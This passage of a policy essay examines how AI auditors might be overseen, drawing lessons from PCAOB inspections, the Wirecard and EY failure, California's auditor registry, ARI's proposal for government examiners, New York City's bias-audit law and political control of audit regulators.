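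The sharp fall in 2025 has also raised suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the board could have dropped some of the findings its staff proposed. The post describes this explanation as speculation. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent.

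Smaller US firms, which have much less political influence, improved more than the Big Four, which casts some doubt on the theory that the board favoured the Big Four. Inspectors could still have become more lenient with US firms in general. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than the year before, so the American improvement looks odd. The PCAOB could settle much of this by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why, as the US Government Accountability Office must do for significant changes to its reports.

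Inspection should be easier to organise for AI audits because there will be so few of them. If Illinois gets six audits a year, an inspector could read every file instead of guessing which ones were risky. But inspectors who understand the files would be hard to find.

### Wirecard and the limits of liability

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for more than a decade, as The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reported.

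Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018 and sanctioned EY and five auditors. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. The ban did not cover renewals of existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*.

The breaches concerned how EY did the work. Rules on shareholdings, consulting and rotation can't prevent such breaches, because an auditor with no ties to the company can still accept a false bank statement without checking it with the bank. A panel of AI experts could make the same kind of mistake by accepting a developer's logs without testing whether they were complete.

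In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second auditor, KPMG, to investigate allegations in the press. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's revenue. KPMG did better than the first auditor, though it had the advantage that journalists had already told it where to look. Wirecard was paying KPMG too, so an auditor paid by its client can still report bad news when the question is specific and the public is waiting for the answer.

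The regulator had an independence problem of its own. Its head, Ralf Bose, told a parliamentary inquiry that he had traded Wirecard shares in spring 2020, while his office was looking into EY.

Efforts to hold EY liable for investors' losses have been slow. Thousands of Wirecard shareholders hoped to recover their money from the firm through a test case, which settles questions common to many lawsuits. A Munich court ruled against them in February 2025, and Germany's highest civil court upheld the decision in October 2026, as Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports. Schebitz (2026) explains in *Wirecard* that claims against the auditor did not fall under the old law on investor test cases. The ruling doesn't clear EY. According to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026), the investors' lawyers welcomed it and want to resume individual lawsuits that courts had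 suspended. The regulator never decided whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, so the investors can't rely on the regulator to establish either.

An auditor who expects any lawsuit to last six years or more will worry more about next year's contract. AI auditors may have even less to fear from lawsuits, because someone harmed by a cyberattack would struggle to show that a better audit would have prevented it. But a single catastrophe could lead to claims far larger than a small evaluator could pay. Fathom notes that it is almost entirely unresolved who pays when a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm, and that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators.

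A reasonable compromise would be to require auditors to carry insurance and to limit claims for ordinary negligence but not for deliberate deception. Insurers would then have their own reason to check how carefully an auditor works.

### Registration before standards

California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. Auditors will pay a yearly fee and receive a registration number, which they must display in their advertising. According to CalMatters, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates and reports back to the agency.

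This gives the state something to take away from a bad auditor, but the process depends largely on complaints, and a developer that has received a flattering report won't complain. The person most likely to know about a skipped test is a junior employee of the audit firm, so the law's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers may expose more bad audits than the public complaint form.

A registry also needs regular upkeep. In November 2026, the PCAOB announced in *All Auditor Updates* (2026) that 97 registered audit firms had received notices of "Delinquency and Impending Withdrawal".

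Businesses object that states are regulating auditors before anyone has agreed how they should do their work. TechNet, an industry group, complained about the lack of national standards for the Illinois audits, and the complaint applies equally to a registry. Some auditors agree that standards are lacking. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that the field is "still the Wild West". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs another evaluation company, said that she always works with the client to define what a good result would be. That may produce a more relevant test, but it also gives the client some control over the standard.

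SB 813, California's other new law, is meant to fill part of this gap. The agency is due to finish deciding how to designate independent verification organisations a year before registration becomes compulsory. But designation is voluntary, so an auditor could be registered without meeting the higher standard that designation requires.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations, and called the laws a first step. OpenAI described them as a step in the right direction, though it would prefer federal requirements.

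I think registering auditors first is fine as long as nobody mistakes the number for a sign of quality.

Customers could easily take an auditor's registration number to mean that the state has assessed the auditor's competence, since every registered auditor has to advertise the number. The agency could require a sentence beside the number saying that the state has made no such assessment.

### Private verifiers or government examiners

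*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the US government examine frontier developers itself. Accredited private verifiers could eventually help check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but no private body could ever decide whether the framework is good enough. Leaving that decision to the government would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, in which the developer sets much of the standard it has to meet.

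Private verifiers would enter in stages, and only in areas where the government had certified that enough of them were qualified:

1. The government does all the examinations.
2. The government and a verifier chosen by the developer both examine each area of risk.
3. The developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another.

In the last stage, the government would still do some examinations in every area so that it could repeat the verifiers' work. It would also inspect the verifiers, much as the PCAOB inspects accountants. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. A marked difference between two assessments would trigger a review, and a verifier that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

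This is a good design because the assigned verifier provides a check on the one the developer chose. A lenient verifier would have to explain why it missed something the assigned one found. The plan is also demanding, because it covers five areas of risk and each developer could need ten separate examinations in the last stage. ARI admits that a healthy market of verifiers might never emerge.

ARI would apply the same stages to liability. Verifiers could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was also examining the same area, but would lose it once people relied mainly on their work. Developers would never gain immunity by passing an audit. California's SB 813 is more generous to developers because it lets them use recognised audits as evidence in court.

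Supporters of private verification start from a different problem, the number of uses that need checking. Fathom points out that the same model can be used for customer service, clinical recommendations and loan decisions, and can fail differently in each. No government could examine every use. Financial auditing and product testing grew into professions with codes of conduct, accreditation and clear liability, and Fathom wants AI assurance to do the same before a disaster forces the change. Fathom and the auditors it interviewed have an interest in the outcome, but the argument about scale is right.

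ARI expects the government to need help eventually because of the volume of work, rather than a lack of competence. Brundage and colleagues were more doubtful that governments could hire enough specialists. Both could be right, since a government might recruit 100 excellent examiners but not 2,000. The argument from volume is much weaker for frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

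Private verifiers and government examiners would also come from the same small group of people. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California must strengthen its system for assessing AI as it implements its 2025 law on frontier models. By the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the state's emergency services office, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but government examiners would need cooling-off periods just as private ones would.

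### An audit law with little effect

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results if they use software to help choose job candidates, but these audits have had few consequences.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators conventionally treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

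In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves (2024) found only about 20 published audits by March 2024 in a city with some 200,000 employers. A few employers had published audits and later taken them down. The report draws on interviews with auditors and other experts, but it gives the total as 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another.

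Twenty is a very small number for a city that size, but the comparison with 200,000 employers exaggerates the failure, because many of them probably don't use such software. Nobody knows how many should have published an audit. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" a decision, so an employer can argue that it doesn't apply because a person always makes the final choice.

Groves blames weak penalties, among other things, but the low chance of a fine probably mattered more than its size. The fines are $500 to $1,500 a day. At the higher rate, a year's violation would cost about $548,000, which would worry most employers if they expected to pay it. Some auditors said their clients preferred to wait and see whether the city would enforce the law. Publishing could also be riskier than staying silent, since a ratio below 0.8 might invite a lawsuit.

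Even an employer that published a result showing severe bias could keep using the tool, because the law doesn't require anyone to fix the bias. The audits were also often unreliable because data was missing, a problem that rules about the auditor's independence could not solve. Many employers didn't record applicants' sex or ethnicity, and one company assumed that half its applicants were women.

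The law did have some benefits. It gave auditors a standard test, and some companies adopted better practices more widely.

Illinois should find it easier to enforce its audits, because a missing report from one of a handful of famous developers will be easy to notice. But its attorney general still has to act when a report is bad. In Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution were mostly those dirty enough to expect a closure notice.

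### Political control of the checkers

Governments appoint most of the bodies that check auditors, and can weaken them without changing their independence rules. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. In 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the board members' strong protection from removal.

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, calls the board "defanged". Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before Williams left and five in the rest of the year, a fall from about four a month to one. Williams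 may have hurried to finish cases before leaving, which would explain some of the difference.

The new chair of the US audit board, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could let the board inspect more audits, but it could also let firms steer inspectors away from their worst work unless the board keeps choosing some audits at random.

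A government that wanted its country's developers to win a technological race might underfund an AI panel, while one that disliked a particular company might want the panel to write a harsh report about it. ARI writes that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A panel's findings could make such a decision look scientific, and the panel's independence from the developer would make the findings more convincing.

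The panel is more independent when several bodies share the appointments and, where the constitution allows it, members can be removed only for cause. It also needs funding that a minister can't cut in response to a report, such as a levy fixed by law for five years at a time. It should publish its criteria before each audit and let dissenting members publish their reasons, so that outsiders can see when a finding departs from the evidence.

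Another country's examiners could also serve as a check, because the largest developers sell the same models in the United States and Europe. If an American panel cleared a model and the European Commission's experts found a serious flaw in the same version, both would have to explain the difference, and neither government could silence the other's experts.
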